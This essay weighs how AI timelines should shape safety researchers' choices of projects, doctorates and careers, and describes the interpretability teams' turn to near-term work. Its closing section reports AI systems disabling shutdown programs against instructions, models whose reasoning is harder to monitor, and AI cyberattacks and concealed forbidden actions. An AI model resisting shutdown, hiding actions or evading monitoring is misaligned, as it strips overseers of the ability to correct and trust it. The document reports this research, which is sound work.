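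Engineering work loses value if nobody needs it yet, because AI systems may be able to do it much faster later. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes to Anthropic's software, work that the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. A researcher who plans to spend a year building software for experiments in 2028 should probably wait. A monitoring tool is worth building now if developers need it for the systems they run today, and a working tool can also help an unknown researcher earn a developer's trust.

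That trust may be the hardest part to speed up. In the earlier example, the theory of agency would take ten years to pay off, including five years of research. If AI did the research ten times faster, the total would still be five and a half years, because learning the area, convincing people and getting the theory adopted would take another five. With a median of two years, the theory's chance of being in time would rise from 3% to 15%. If a theorist learned the area and convinced a developer that her approach deserved computing power before the speed-up, only the research and its adoption would remain, taking about two years in all. Companies may also want experts to supervise large numbers of AI researchers, as one of Nesov's commenters predicted, and they are more likely to hire someone whose work they already know.

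## What does it cost to hedge between short and long timelines?

Hedging means preparing for more than one possible arrival date for transformative AI. A researcher who thinks it could arrive in three years or in thirty might divide her week between the monitoring tool and the theory of agency. She could also look for one project that does tolerably well on every timeline, or finish something quick and review her forecast before starting something slow. Of these options, dividing her time usually means giving up the most.

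### Dividing one person's time

Suppose a researcher has four years, and it takes her 18 months to become productive in any new area. If she works in one area, she gets 2.5 productive years. If she works in two, learning takes three years and she has one productive year left to split between them.

| Years available | One area, 18 months to learn | Two areas, 18 months each | One area, 3 months to learn | Two areas, 3 months each |
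|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 0 | 2.75 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 1 | 3.75 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 8.5 | 7 | 9.75 | 9.5 |

Researchers who split their work between two areas have to spend time learning the second, which matters most when they have little time. So those most worried about short timelines lose the most by splitting their work, unless the areas are easy to learn or they already know both.

Dividing time also delays results, even for someone with nothing to learn. In *The Inefficiency of Worker Time Use*, Coviello, Ichino and Persico (2015) studied Italian judges who received equal workloads by lottery. Judges who kept more trials open took longer to get through their cases, though their decisions were appealed no more often. The economists had earlier derived a similar result mathematically in *Time Allocation and Task Juggling* (2014), where a worker with too many open projects finishes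 fewer and takes longer over each.

Part of the delay comes from dividing time between projects. If a researcher does two one-year projects one after the other, the first is ready after a year. If she alternates between them, neither is ready until the end of the second year. With a median of two years until transformative AI, she finishes an average of 1.21 projects before it arrives if she works in order, and 1 if she alternates.

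Dividing her time makes more sense if extra work in the same area quickly becomes less useful. Suppose she needs 18 months to learn each area, and after that must do four times as much work in an area to double the value of what she produces there. If she has four years, working in one area still produces about 12% more value than splitting her time between two. If she has ten years, splitting her time produces about 28% more value than working in one.

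Experience may also help. *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* found that when researchers specialised by one standard deviation more, their papers received about 25% more citations, though the gain was smaller later in their careers. Citations measure attention from other scientists, not usefulness to an AI developer.

### A project that suits every timeline

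*Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* argues that a researcher who wants to do as much good as possible on average has no reason to split her work between timelines just to hedge. ("Argmax" is the mathematical term for the option with the highest value.) The post advises readers to write down how likely they think AGI is in 2027, 2032 and 2042, what plan they would follow if they were certain of each date, and how much good each plan would do. They should then follow the plan with the highest probability-weighted value, though readers who dislike risk may mix plans.

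In the invented example below, the chance of early arrival is 40%. The testing environment is the secure setting described earlier for studying AI systems, and it would be useful for many kinds of AI.

| Plan | Value if AI arrives early | Value if AI arrives late | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring tools | 6 | 1 | 3.0 |
| Theory of agency | 0 | 6 | 3.6 |
| Half of each, with no learning costs | 3 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
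| Testing environment | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |

If a researcher splits her effort equally between a plan for short timelines and a plan for long ones, the expected value is the average of the two, so splitting can't beat the better plan unless returns diminish. It does protect her from achieving nothing, which she may care about, but that does more for her own record than for the world.

The testing environment is the best choice here, although it isn't the best for either date alone. Someone following the post's steps literally could miss it, because she would list only the plans she would choose if she were certain of the date. It remains the best choice for any chance of early arrival between a third and 60%, so a researcher in that range can ignore most changes in her forecast. But a project that is useful on every timeline still has to be useful enough. If the testing environment were worth 3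 on each date instead of 4, it would never be the best choice.

One commenter on *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* raised a practical problem. Suppose a researcher would have eight times as much impact if AI arrives late, but thinks an early arrival is seven times as likely. Preparing for the late date has just 14% or so more expected impact, and she would spend years working for a future she doesn't expect. She could easily lose that advantage if she finds the work hard to believe in.

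### Whether to stop debating timelines

Some campaigners for a pause in AI development say people should stop debating timelines and choose actions that make sense on almost any of them. They argue that a plan is too fragile if each new forecast changes it. They have seen people abandon projects that would have been most useful in 2029 and spend months looking for faster ones, which turned out worse. The abandoned projects might have done some good before 2029, and AI might have arrived later than the median forecast.

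This is good advice for anyone who treats a median as a deadline, but someone who plans over the whole distribution already avoids that mistake. In his essay for Forethought, Ord divides Kokotajlo's forecast by US presidential term, with 28% in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% in later ones. Someone who prepared only for the most likely term would ignore 65% of the probability.

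A researcher also needs a rough forecast to know which projects are robust. The testing environment is the best choice for someone who gives early arrival a 40% chance, but not for someone who gives it 10% or 90%. Even the value of campaigning for a pause depends somewhat on when AI arrives, because a treaty that takes ten years to negotiate won't help if AI is three years away.

A commenter on Delaney suggested a table with possible actions as rows, date ranges as columns, and a rating of high, medium or low in each cell. A researcher could fill one in for her own options in an afternoon. If one project rated well in most columns, she could stop reading forecasts for a while. If none did, she would know which dates she needed to think harder about.

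### Why a field can hedge more cheaply

Ten people can split between two areas so that nobody has to learn both. Suppose they have four years, and each area takes 18 months to learn. If five people learn each area, the group has 25 productive years in total. If all ten learn both, it has 10. A field can therefore prepare for several dates while most of its members specialise. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord recommends a portfolio of work that would hold up whether AGI arrives next year or after 2040. Such a portfolio is much more practical for a field than for one person.

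However, the division may not happen without coordination. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* argues that people should work on what would help if AGI takes 20 or 50 years, as well as on what would help within ten. A passage from it, quoted in the comments on *Consider chilling out in 2028*, warns that even when everyone shares a correct forecast, each funder may pay for only the top few projects on the list. If those are projects that help within ten years, projects that help only after thirty get nothing.

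A researcher should therefore ask what other people are doing before she specialises. Suppose a field of ten gives early arrival a 60% chance and, as in Cotton-Barratt's model, an extra person's value is inversely proportional to the number already preparing for the same date. If nine people are preparing for the early date and one for the late date, the next person does six times as much good by preparing for the late one. The advantage disappears if six are preparing for the early date and four for the late one. This calculation leaves out people who will join later and can prepare for the late date then, so it exaggerates the case for joining the smaller group now.

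It is hard to tell whether alignment research focuses too much on short timelines. Ord thinks governments, academics and civil society do too little to prepare for short timelines, but that people already working on AI risk prepare for them heavily and may even be betting on them. He isn't sure, because nobody knows everything the field is working on. He cites seeing far more pleas for work on very short timelines than on long ones, but this is weak evidence because urgent work may simply produce more pleas. He also wrote before Lifland's group moved its forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher to 2027, and anyone who agrees with the group has less reason to worry about too much focus on short timelines.

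### Which mistake costs more

Expecting AI to arrive later than it does looks like a worse mistake than expecting it too early, because a plan for an early date is easier to abandon, as Delaney argues. That is a good reason to lean towards the early date if people do make a new plan when AI hasn't arrived by then.

Choices that are each right on a researcher's forecast may still add up to a poor result. Suppose her median forecast for transformative AI is always two years away. Each year she builds another one-year tool instead of starting an eight-year theory project, and after ten years she has mostly obsolete tools and no theory. Her original forecast gave only a 3% chance of ten years passing without transformative AI, so she should have begun to doubt it long before the tenth year.

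Years of emergency work can also wear people out. *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a post from mid-2025, compares people in a burning house, where fear can help them escape quickly, with people in a house that is sinking into quicksand over several decades. The second danger may be just as deadly, but frightened people will be exhausted long before they find a way out. The post suggests that the AI safety community has spent about two decades trying to frighten people into action, and that this may have made some of them careless about honesty and how they treat others. It speculates that some of the fear comes from early childhood trauma, but acknowledges that this explanation may be wrong.

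*What should you change in response to an “emergency”?* gives a more practical version of the argument. Skipping sleep can help someone with a deadline in five hours, but not someone with a deadline in a year. People should also be slower to sacrifice their general abilities when they don't know how to solve the problem, because they may turn out to need them. The post argues that AI risk is a problem of this kind, and bases its case more on the lack of a known solution than on any forecast.

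*Spencer Greenberg on staying sane* (2026) gives some evidence of strain. It describes a survey by Greenberg's team of about 80 people working on AI safety, other existential risks, animal welfare and similar causes. Burnout affected 59% of them, and 68% had trouble switching off from work. Just over half said such problems made them at least moderately less effective, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. The survey is small and covers several causes, so it can't show how much of the strain comes from short timelines.

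A rough calculation shows when a sprint is worth the risk. Suppose a researcher does 20% more work for two years, gaining 0.4 of a year's work, and then loses a year to exhaustion if AI hasn't arrived. The sprint is worthwhile only if AI has more than a 60% chance of arriving within the two years. If the chance of exhaustion is 50%, that threshold falls to 20%. Someone who gives early work extra weight because of its leverage would accept somewhat lower chances.

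One commenter on the 2028 post thought that "sprinting now and chilling in 2028 seems like exactly the wrong policy". He wanted most people to take things easier now and work harder as the end approaches, while a few always sprint in case it comes early. He made an exception for anyone who believes the end is less than two years away. As of late 2026, many more people believe that than when he wrote.

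### The cost of changing direction

If a researcher needs 18 months to learn an area and changes areas every 18 months, she never does productive work. If she changes every three years, she spends half her time learning. Leading developers release new models every few months, so she would lose too much time if she reconsidered her whole career after each one.

If changing areas takes 1.5 productive years, a researcher with four years left has only 2.5 to spend in the new area, so it has to be worth at least 1.6 times as much per year as the old one. With ten years left, it needs to be worth only about 1.2 times as much. Shorter timelines can make a quick project more attractive but also make it harder to justify the time lost in moving to it.

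Researchers who change areas may lose more than the time they spend learning. Hill, Yin and colleagues examined millions of papers and patents and found a "pivot penalty": the further researchers moved from their earlier work, the less impact the new work had. The penalty appears as early as doctoral admissions. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that doctoral programmes were less likely to admit applicants from another discipline, and that those who enrolled were less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce exceptional research. A recommendation from someone who had published in the new discipline seemed to remove about three-quarters of the disadvantage at admission. An alignment researcher who wants to change areas might therefore first look for a collaborator in the new area.

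These studies mostly concern moves between distant subjects. A move from one kind of monitoring to another should set a researcher back much less. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* found that the most productive scientists changed topic less than others in the first twelve years of their careers, but more later on. Older scientists may be able to change topic because they have students and colleagues who already know the new subject, so the finding doesn't prove that changing topic helps them.

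### Working in sequence, with a review

A researcher can often prepare for both short and long timelines by doing the quick project first. In the earlier comparison, project A is worth 1 and takes one year, and project B is worth 4 and takes eight. With a median timeline of five years, doing A and then B has a combined expected value of 2.02, compared with 1.61 for doing B first. Doing B first would be better only if B were worth more than about fourteen times as much as A, or about nine times with a median of thirty years.

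The end of A is also a good time to review her forecast, because she has no half-finished work to abandon. Suppose her median by then is equally likely to be two years or twenty. If she has committed to B, her expected value from that point is 1.64. It rises to 1.87 if she can choose between B and another tool as good as A, because she would build the tool if her median were two years.

She will get more from the review if she decides in advance what would change her mind. The 2028 post proposes that people reconsider their focus on doom in January 2028 if the world still looks much as it did in 2025. It calls this a "stop loss order", after an investor's instruction to a broker to sell a share if its price falls to a set level. The investor chooses the level while calm, and so doesn't have to decide in a panic.

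Several commenters on *Consider chilling out in 2028* thought this was the wrong date. One said that most people he knew with fairly short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period, so they would learn little from an uneventful 2027. Another expected the growth of computing power for AI to slow substantially by about 2030 and suggested a review in 2032 or 2034. A third suggested checking in 2027 or 2028 whether companies are willing to start building training systems that draw five gigawatts, about the output of five large nuclear reactors.

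A review date is useful if a researcher's competing forecasts disagree about what will happen before then. Suppose she gives equal weight to a fast forecast, with a 20% chance of AGI by the review, and a slow one, with a 2% chance. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, her weight on the fast forecast should fall only from 50% to 45%. If the fast forecast had put the chance at 50%, her weight on it should fall to 34%. Lifland and his colleagues now think there is a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually everything before 2028. January 2028 is now a reasonable review date for anyone deciding how far to trust that group, though it was a poor one for most people in 2025.

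The rule also has to specify what would count as a failed forecast. The post warns that if the events of *AI 2027* don't happen, people could say that the scenario's popularity prevented them and carry on as before. A researcher could commit in writing to reviewing her plan in January 2028, or earlier if outside evaluators find that AI progress at a leading developer has doubled again. She could also commit to changing areas only if the new one is worth 1.6 times as much per year. Between reviews, she could follow Greenberg's advice to choose a few trusted sources and check them at set times.

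She should also choose work that will teach her something before the review. Another commenter on the argmax post pointed out that the plan someone follows affects how good her later estimates will be. A theorist who spends the first year on the easy parts of her theory will learn little about whether it can work. If she starts with the part most likely to fail, she will have a much better estimate of the theory's value by the review, and that value matters as much to her choice as the date does.

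## Is it still worth training for years before contributing?

A researcher can treat training as a project whose result is better work later. She will have contributed more by training than by starting right away once the improvement in her work makes up for what she would have done during the training, which happens some time after she finishes.

Suppose a four-year doctorate would triple her output, and she has *H* years of useful work left before transformative AI arrives. If she starts work now, she produces *H*. If she does the doctorate first and produces nothing during it, she produces 3(*H* − 4). The two are equal when:

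3(*H* − 4) = *H*, so 2*H* = 12 and *H* = 6

Most doctoral students do some useful research. If hers is worth 30% of what she would have produced in a job, it adds 4 × 0.3 = 1.2:

1.2 + 3(*H* − 4) = *H*, so 2*H* = 10.8 and *H* = 5.4

For a doctorate of *d* years that multiplies later output by *k*, with output during the degree at a fraction *r* of the untrained rate:

break-even = *d* × (*k* − *r*) ÷ (*k* − 1)

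The length of the degree matters a good deal. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, written by someone who left a PhD program, says PhDs take three to seven years depending on the country. If we again assume that training triples a researcher's output, and that they produce 30% of their untrained output during the degree, a three-year PhD breaks even about four years after it starts and a seven-year one after about nine and a half.

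Admissions add to the wait because many programmes close applications in December for a start the following September. Someone applying in December 2026 for a four-year doctorate would break even in early 2033. If she expected her useful work to end in early 2031, Redwood Research's median for parity in AI research, it would end two years before she broke even. If she expected it to end in 2038, Ord's median, she would have about five years of useful work after breaking even.

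The table shows how many times more productive a four-year doctorate has to make her to be worth doing, for a given number of useful years.

| Useful years left | Increase needed, no output during degree | Increase needed, 30% output during degree |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.0 times | 3.8 times |
| 7 | 2.3 times | 1.9 times |
| 10 | 1.7 times | 1.5 times |
| 20 | 1.25 times | 1.18 times |
| 25 | 1.19 times | 1.13 times |

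A forum answer, *What should people do differently to contribute to AI safety*, warns against spending six years building career capital (skills, contacts and credentials) if AI is seven years away. Someone who did this would have one year left to contribute, and would have to become seven times as productive to make up for the lost time. In *How should my timelines influence my career choice?*, a master's student in Amsterdam who gave human-level AI a 50% chance within 15 years was thinking of dropping plans for a doctorate and becoming an engineer. With 15 useful years left, a four-year doctorate only has to raise output by about a quarter, so the forecast alone was a weak reason to change course.

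### When the date is uncertain

Lawsen (2023), then a careers adviser at 80,000 Hours, made a similar calculation in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*, using a probability distribution for when AGI will arrive instead of a single date. The Metaculus forecast he used had a median of July 2027, but it also gave a 41% chance that AGI would arrive after January 2029, then six years away, and a 9% chance that it had already arrived. Given the 91% chance that it hadn't, delaying a career by six years would keep 41/91, or 45%, of its value, so the delay would be worthwhile if it slightly more than doubled the person's impact. Lawsen didn't trust the forecast, and thought the proper response was to spread the probability even more widely.

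Uncertainty about when AI will arrive strengthens the case for the doctorate. If AI has the same chance of arriving every year, the four-year doctorate in the example breaks even at a median arrival time of about 2 years, compared with 5.4 years when the date is known. With a median of five years, there is a 43% chance that AI arrives before the researcher finishes, but the degree still nearly doubles her expected output. Most of that gain comes from cases in which AI arrives late and she has many years of tripled output.

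Those are also the cases in which her work may matter least. A commenter on Lawsen's post estimated that the AI safety community was growing by at least 40% a year and would still be growing by 10–20% or more when the danger arrived. Community-building work would then be worth 10–20% more for each year earlier someone did it. If research also loses 15% of its value with each year of delay, the break-even median rises from about 2 years to 3.5.

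Lawsen replied that he had also left out considerations that favor contributing later. Work done just before AGI benefits from a much better picture of what AGI will be like. Experienced researchers may also become more valuable as the field grows, if most newcomers are junior and need direction. The commenter accepted that some work becomes more valuable closer to AGI.

They agreed more than the title suggests. The commenter thought that moving the median from 25 years to 20 would hardly affect the decision, but the probability of AI within ten years could affect it a lot. The table supports this, since the required increase barely changes between 25 and 20 years but more than doubles between ten and five.

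### What the sum leaves out

This calculation assumes that she would never improve without the doctorate. If her output instead doubled steadily over four years in a job, the doctorate would break even after 8.8 years rather than 5.4 with a known date. With an uncertain date, the break-even median rises from about 2 years to 4.4.

The break-even median changes greatly when this is combined with the effect of a growing field. It becomes about 11 years if delayed work loses 10% of its value a year, and about 41 years if it loses 15%. A researcher who has only guessed at these other two numbers would therefore do better to spend months estimating them than refining her AI timeline.

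Students can do useful research during a doctorate, which makes the years of training easier to justify. Lawsen thinks a doctorate usually resembles an entry-level research job more than extra years of school, although the first year or two of an American one often consists largely of classes. If a student's research were as useful as the work she would have done in a job, she would lose nothing by training. But Gleave, Ortega and McGowan warn in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* that by default a student's work may have nothing to do with safety.

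The 30% figure also depends on the timeline. AI that arrives soon will probably come from scaling up current methods, and university researchers have less access to the most advanced models than company staff do. So a student's research is likely to be least useful if AI arrives too soon for her to use her training afterwards. This is less of a problem for theory or for work that small models can support.

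Credentials are useful only if a researcher has time to use them. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, written in late 2024 for people finishing short research programmes, notes that government agencies rely on credentials more than small start-ups do, and that a professor needs a doctorate. Someone who wants a career of this kind but starts work now will end up in a different job, rather than in the same job four years sooner. Credentials matter less in AI companies. According to *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD*, the leaders of the interpretability teams at Google and Anthropic have no graduate degrees.

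She can also leave early. Suppose she learns after one year that only three useful years remain. If she leaves, her total output over the four years is 3.3, compared with 4 if she had never started and 1.2 if she stays to the end. The loss from starting is therefore small if she does leave. *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* says that promising beforehand to reconsider made it easier for its author to go. But the author thinks many students who should quit don't, because it feels like failure.

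Lawsen adds that leaving a doctorate is easier than getting into one, which favours starting. However, a student who learns that timelines are short only because AGI has just arrived has left it too late to quit and contribute. Working now is favoured by the fact that a researcher can always start a doctorate later if she learns that timelines are long.

Finally, AI may change which skills are scarce before a student who starts in September 2027 finishes in 2031, so she has to choose her training without knowing what the job will require. If AI makes part of that training obsolete, so that the degree doubles her output instead of tripling it, the break-even rises from 5.4 years to 6.8. Gleave and his co-authors value a doctorate mainly for teaching people to generate and judge research ideas. AI has so far been worse at this than at coding, so that part of the training looks safer than the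 technical skills, although it also takes the longest to acquire.

### How career advice has changed

80,000 Hours announced in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (March 2025) that it would concentrate on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. It called AGI by 2030 plausible, far sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. It suggested that readers, including those not working on AI, ask whether they were acting in line with their own timelines and whether to choose work that would produce results sooner. It didn't tell anyone to avoid doctorates, but someone who took the 2030 date literally would have had no time to make one worthwhile.

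Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, rewrote its career guide for a new edition in May 2026. In an interview with the organisation that month, he described three scenarios. In the first, AI companies automate AI research within a couple of years, and AGI follows between 2028 and 2030. In the second, bottlenecks delay that automation until the early 2030s. In the third, the current approach becomes too expensive to scale and progress stalls, perhaps for decades.

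Todd's advice depends on how much a person can still improve. An established researcher can concentrate on the short scenario. A student who has just started college might not graduate before AGI in 2029, but after ten years of working her way up in government she might be able to help 10 or 100 times as much. He therefore recommends that young people plan for dates somewhat later than the short scenario, but with much more urgency than they would have needed ten years ago.

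If her impact is her ability multiplied by her leverage, it peaks when another year's growth in her ability only just makes up for the fall in her leverage. That need not be the year he recommends, when the rising curve of her ability crosses the falling curve of her leverage. Becoming ten times as effective in ten years means improving by about 26% a year, so aiming for a later date would increase her impact as long as her leverage fell by less than about 21% a year (1 − 1/1.26). Few people improve that fast for long, and she still has to weigh each date by its probability.

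Todd recommends that people who want to move into the field spend about three months preparing by taking a short course, talking to people at organisations that might hire them, applying for jobs and fellowships, and producing a small piece of work to show. If they get no offers, he suggests they spend one or two years learning a useful skill, in any field, and then reassess. Both steps are much shorter than a doctorate and easier to plan around uncertain timelines.

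Ord is more favourable to long training. His essay for Forethought lists completing a doctorate among the actions that people undervalue when they take a three-year view. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), recorded in July, he rejected the advice that everyone should do only work that produces results within a year or two.

### What mentors and training programmes recommend

Adam Gleave runs the alignment non-profit FAR.AI, and the doctorate essay mainly reflects his opinions. He limits his recommendation to people who want to become research leads, who set a research direction and supervise others. He thinks learning to do this takes about five years. The training looks unattractive to him if transformative AI is likely within five years, the threshold Wentworth also used for recruiting beginners, and much better if it is ten years away.

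He thinks the years are hard to shorten because students need feedback to learn which ideas are promising. Testing an idea can take six months, but an experienced mentor can often judge it at once. A student who brings a mentor one idea a week therefore gets feedback about 26 times as often as someone who has to finish each project to find out. Someone working alone might need much longer than five years to learn the same judgement. For most other roles, Gleave and colleagues say that a doctorate is not the best preparation and that people will learn to carry out research sooner on a strong engineering team.

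Ryan Kidd co-directs MATS, a training programme for safety researchers that sees many people facing this choice. In Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, he calls staying in academia through a doctorate a strong option for many people. He says participants who arrive with research experience do much better on average, while many people who do only moderate retraining can't get hired. Safety organisations have money and vacancies, but their teams are growing so fast that they need people who can soon lead projects or manage others.

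Kidd plans around a median AGI date of about 2033, with a 20% chance of AGI by 2028. If AGI arrived exactly on that median, someone who started a four-year doctorate in September 2027 would roughly break even. A doctorate looks worse under the more recent forecast by Lifland and his colleagues, who expect the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. If the median is one year away, the doctorate in the example cuts the student's expected output by more than half.

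There is little data on what people entering the field choose. The median MATS participant is 27, about 15% already have a doctorate, and 20% have no bachelor's degree. People can therefore enter the programme without long training, but these figures cover only the applicants MATS selected, and they don't include how many went on to a doctorate or gave one up because of timelines.

### Can people help without the training?

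The calculation so far assumes that an untrained researcher produces something useful. *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* questions that assumption. It describes newcomers who adopt short timelines and drop everything to work on projects that might produce results quickly, although many of them lack the experience to make much difference if AI does arrive soon. If a newcomer can do little on a short timeline whatever she chooses, the chance of a short timeline should hardly affect her decision, and she should train for the longer timelines on which she could contribute.

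A commenter replied that people overestimate how much experience they need. A few newcomers had made useful contributions in their first year, though they generally had a background in machine learning or AI, and several respected senior researchers had only a few years' experience. Being one researcher among 300 now also seems more useful than being one among 1,500 later.

Both may be right about different people. If her output without training were only a quarter of what the example assumes, her output after the doctorate were unchanged, and she produced nothing during it, the break-even would fall from 6 years to about 4.4, only a few months after she graduates. A machine-learning engineer who can already run experiments is in a very different position because the doctorate improves on work she could start immediately.

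Work outside research is another alternative to training. Todd reports that organisations working on AI risk often say they are short of people in operations and communications, and thinks newcomers can move into such roles within a couple of months. Someone who believes she has nothing to offer on a short timeline should check whether she has considered roles outside research.

She can test some of this before committing to a PhD. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* estimates that applying takes a few days to a few weeks and costs about $80 per programme, and notes that an applicant can wait until the following September to decide whether to start. The nine months in between give her time to follow Todd's three-month plan and see whether anyone will hire her without the degree.

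## Why did interpretability teams turn to work with near-term uses?

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it no longer aimed to understand neural networks completely. Anthropic's team described a similar change a year later. Both teams published their reasons, so readers can check how much timelines influenced their decisions.

### The original aim

Training automatically sets the billions of numbers that give a neural network its abilities, and nobody can tell what the network will do by reading them. Ambitious interpretability tries to turn these numbers into something like a program that a person can follow. Researchers look for meaningful parts, work out what each one does, and trace how they combine to produce an answer. If researchers could do this for a whole model, they could search it for hidden goals before it acted on them.

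This was a long-term bet because nobody knew what the parts were. The obvious candidates were neurons, the network's basic units, but many of them seemed to respond to several unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls a famous neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

Small networks were no easier to understand. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reported that, as far as the team knew, nobody could explain how a network with even one layer of neurons between input and output recognises handwritten digits. The team had started with digits because it expected them to be easier than language, but they were harder than expected, and the team moved on to language models without solving the problem.

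The most important use of interpretability is to rule out hidden goals, and a partial explanation of a model is much less useful for this than a full one. If researchers understand 90% of a model, the other 10% could still contain a hidden goal.

### The sparse autoencoder episode

The leading explanation for neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts was superposition, in which a network represents concepts with overlapping sets of neurons to fit in more of them. If that is right, researchers have to separate the concepts before they can study anything else. They built sparse autoencoders to do this.

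A sparse autoencoder is a neural network that researchers train on the activity inside another, more complex model. It represents the activity at one point in that model as a combination of "features" drawn from a very large set, then reconstructs the original activity from those features. Researchers train it to reconstruct the activity accurately while using only a few features at a time. They hope each feature will then correspond to one concept that a person can recognise.

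The first results were exciting. By January 2024 Anthropic had extracted features from models with billions of parameters, including one that responded to the idea of uniqueness expressed in many languages. *The Story So Far*, a history for general readers, says that tens of millions of dollars went into the field, but by 2024–2025 everyone was confused again.

Anthropic had already warned in its 2024 notes that it couldn't tell whether the meaningful-looking features it found in digit-recognising networks were real parts of the network or just groups of similar images. An autoencoder needed either about as many features as there were images or many features active at once to rebuild a network's activity accurately.

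Later that year, *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) made the loss of accuracy easier to judge by comparing it to a cut in training compute. When researchers replaced the activity in one layer of a language model with an autoencoder's reconstruction, the model usually predicted text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. To study how features interact, they would have to replace the activity in several layers, which could reduce accuracy further. Bushnaq thought many people had missed the problem because papers reported the loss on a scale that made it look small.

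Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and now thinks it made significant tactical errors. It had judged its progress mainly by how accurately an autoencoder could rebuild a model's activity with a given number of features. The error fell, but nobody knew how low it had to be, or what an autoencoder with a slightly lower error could do that the previous one couldn't.

The team learned more from trying to use the autoencoders. It had predicted that a classifier built from readable features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Attempts to remove chosen knowledge from a model also went badly. In the Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit, autoencoders were no better at suppressing the model's recognition of tests than steering with a direction from one pair of contrasting prompts. The autoencoders were good at revealing things nobody had thought to look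 for, such as a model's internal record of which people and places it can recall facts about. The team still considers them useful, but not enough to justify the effort the field was putting into them.

A feature that looks meaningful may also be an accident. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that several popular methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of untrained networks. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people. The standard analysis found activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. The paper recommends testing each explanation against explicit alternatives. Google DeepMind's insistence on practical tests is another way to address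 the problem, since an accidental feature is unlikely to help with a real task.

### Google DeepMind's new strategy

The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Neel Nanda and seven colleagues, drops the goal of complete reverse-engineering and makes sparse autoencoders a lower priority. A project now starts from a goal that would help the arrival of AGI go well, such as stopping future models from behaving differently when they recognise a test. Researchers then choose a "proxy task" that they can measure on a current model and that should track progress towards the goal. In this case, they might take a model that already behaves differently in tests and try to stop it from doing so.

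They can still follow their curiosity, but within limits. The team aims to drop an idea if it shows no sign of working within about two weeks. It also tries the simplest methods first, even if they don't involve looking inside the model.

An investigation by one interpretability team shows why teams turned to work with near-term uses. In an experiment, an AI system working through a series of mathematics problems was warned that it would be shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown program, even when the instructions asked it not to, which looked like self-protection. The researchers read the written reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and found that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they changed the instructions to say that shutdown came first, it always complied, so they never needed more laborious methods. Another group later found that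 some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instructions, so the explanation may not hold for every model.

The post lists the beliefs that the team's strategy depends on, including "We want our work to pay off within ~10 years". The team is uncertain when AGI will arrive, but it thinks the next two to five years are likely enough that it particularly values work that would be useful in that time. It considers those timelines the most important to influence. It also says that research aimed at early arrival is easier to test, because current systems are better stand-ins for AI that arrives soon.

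The team adds that short feedback loops would still matter "even if AGI is 20 years away". It believes that long-term progress usually consists of shorter steps, and that researchers make faster progress when they can test each step. It thinks either this belief or the chance of early AGI is enough to justify some of its approach. Someone confident in very long timelines could reject the team's urgency, but if the team is right about feedback loops, they should still look for a way to test each insight.

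The team doesn't ask everyone to follow it. It can't rule out that the old aim would succeed with more time and money, and its members disagree about how much curiosity-driven work the field needs. It still wants the next person who joins to work on something practical.

### Anthropic's change

Anthropic's team already favored exploration over measurable tasks. Google DeepMind's post contrasts its approach with that of Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic, then five people. Lindsey found objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not much help during the research. One project his group supervised began with the question "What is the Assistant?" and ran for a month or two without a clear goal before the researchers found a pattern of activity that seemed to represent the model's usual character. They then tested whether strengthening the pattern would make the model harder to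 manipulate.

That kind of exploration can fit a short or long timeline, but its purpose changed. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, says the team's main focus had been a long-term programme to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully. Over the previous year, the team had shifted towards research likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards new ways of describing how models think.

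That is much shorter than Google DeepMind's ten-year horizon. If the median estimate for the arrival of transformative AI is two years away, an 18-month project has a 59% chance of being ready in time.

Lindsey's first reason for the change is that safety work on current models needs interpretability now. Anthropic wants to understand misaligned behaviour, catch it during training and deployment, and predict how new training will affect a model.

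The second reason is that people may soon learn less by reading a model's outputs and written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The simple method that explained Gemini's resistance to shutdown would fail on a model that didn't write down what was driving its choice. Researchers would then have to use tools that examine the model's internal activity instead. Those tools need to be ready by the time written reasoning stops being informative, which could be well before transformative AI arrives.

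Third, AI systems have caused real incidents. Lindsey mentions cyberattacks by Claude and other AIs on real people and computer systems, and attempts to hide forbidden actions. Investigators want to know the model's reasoning at the time and what in its situation influenced it. Anthropic also has to explain the causes to the public.

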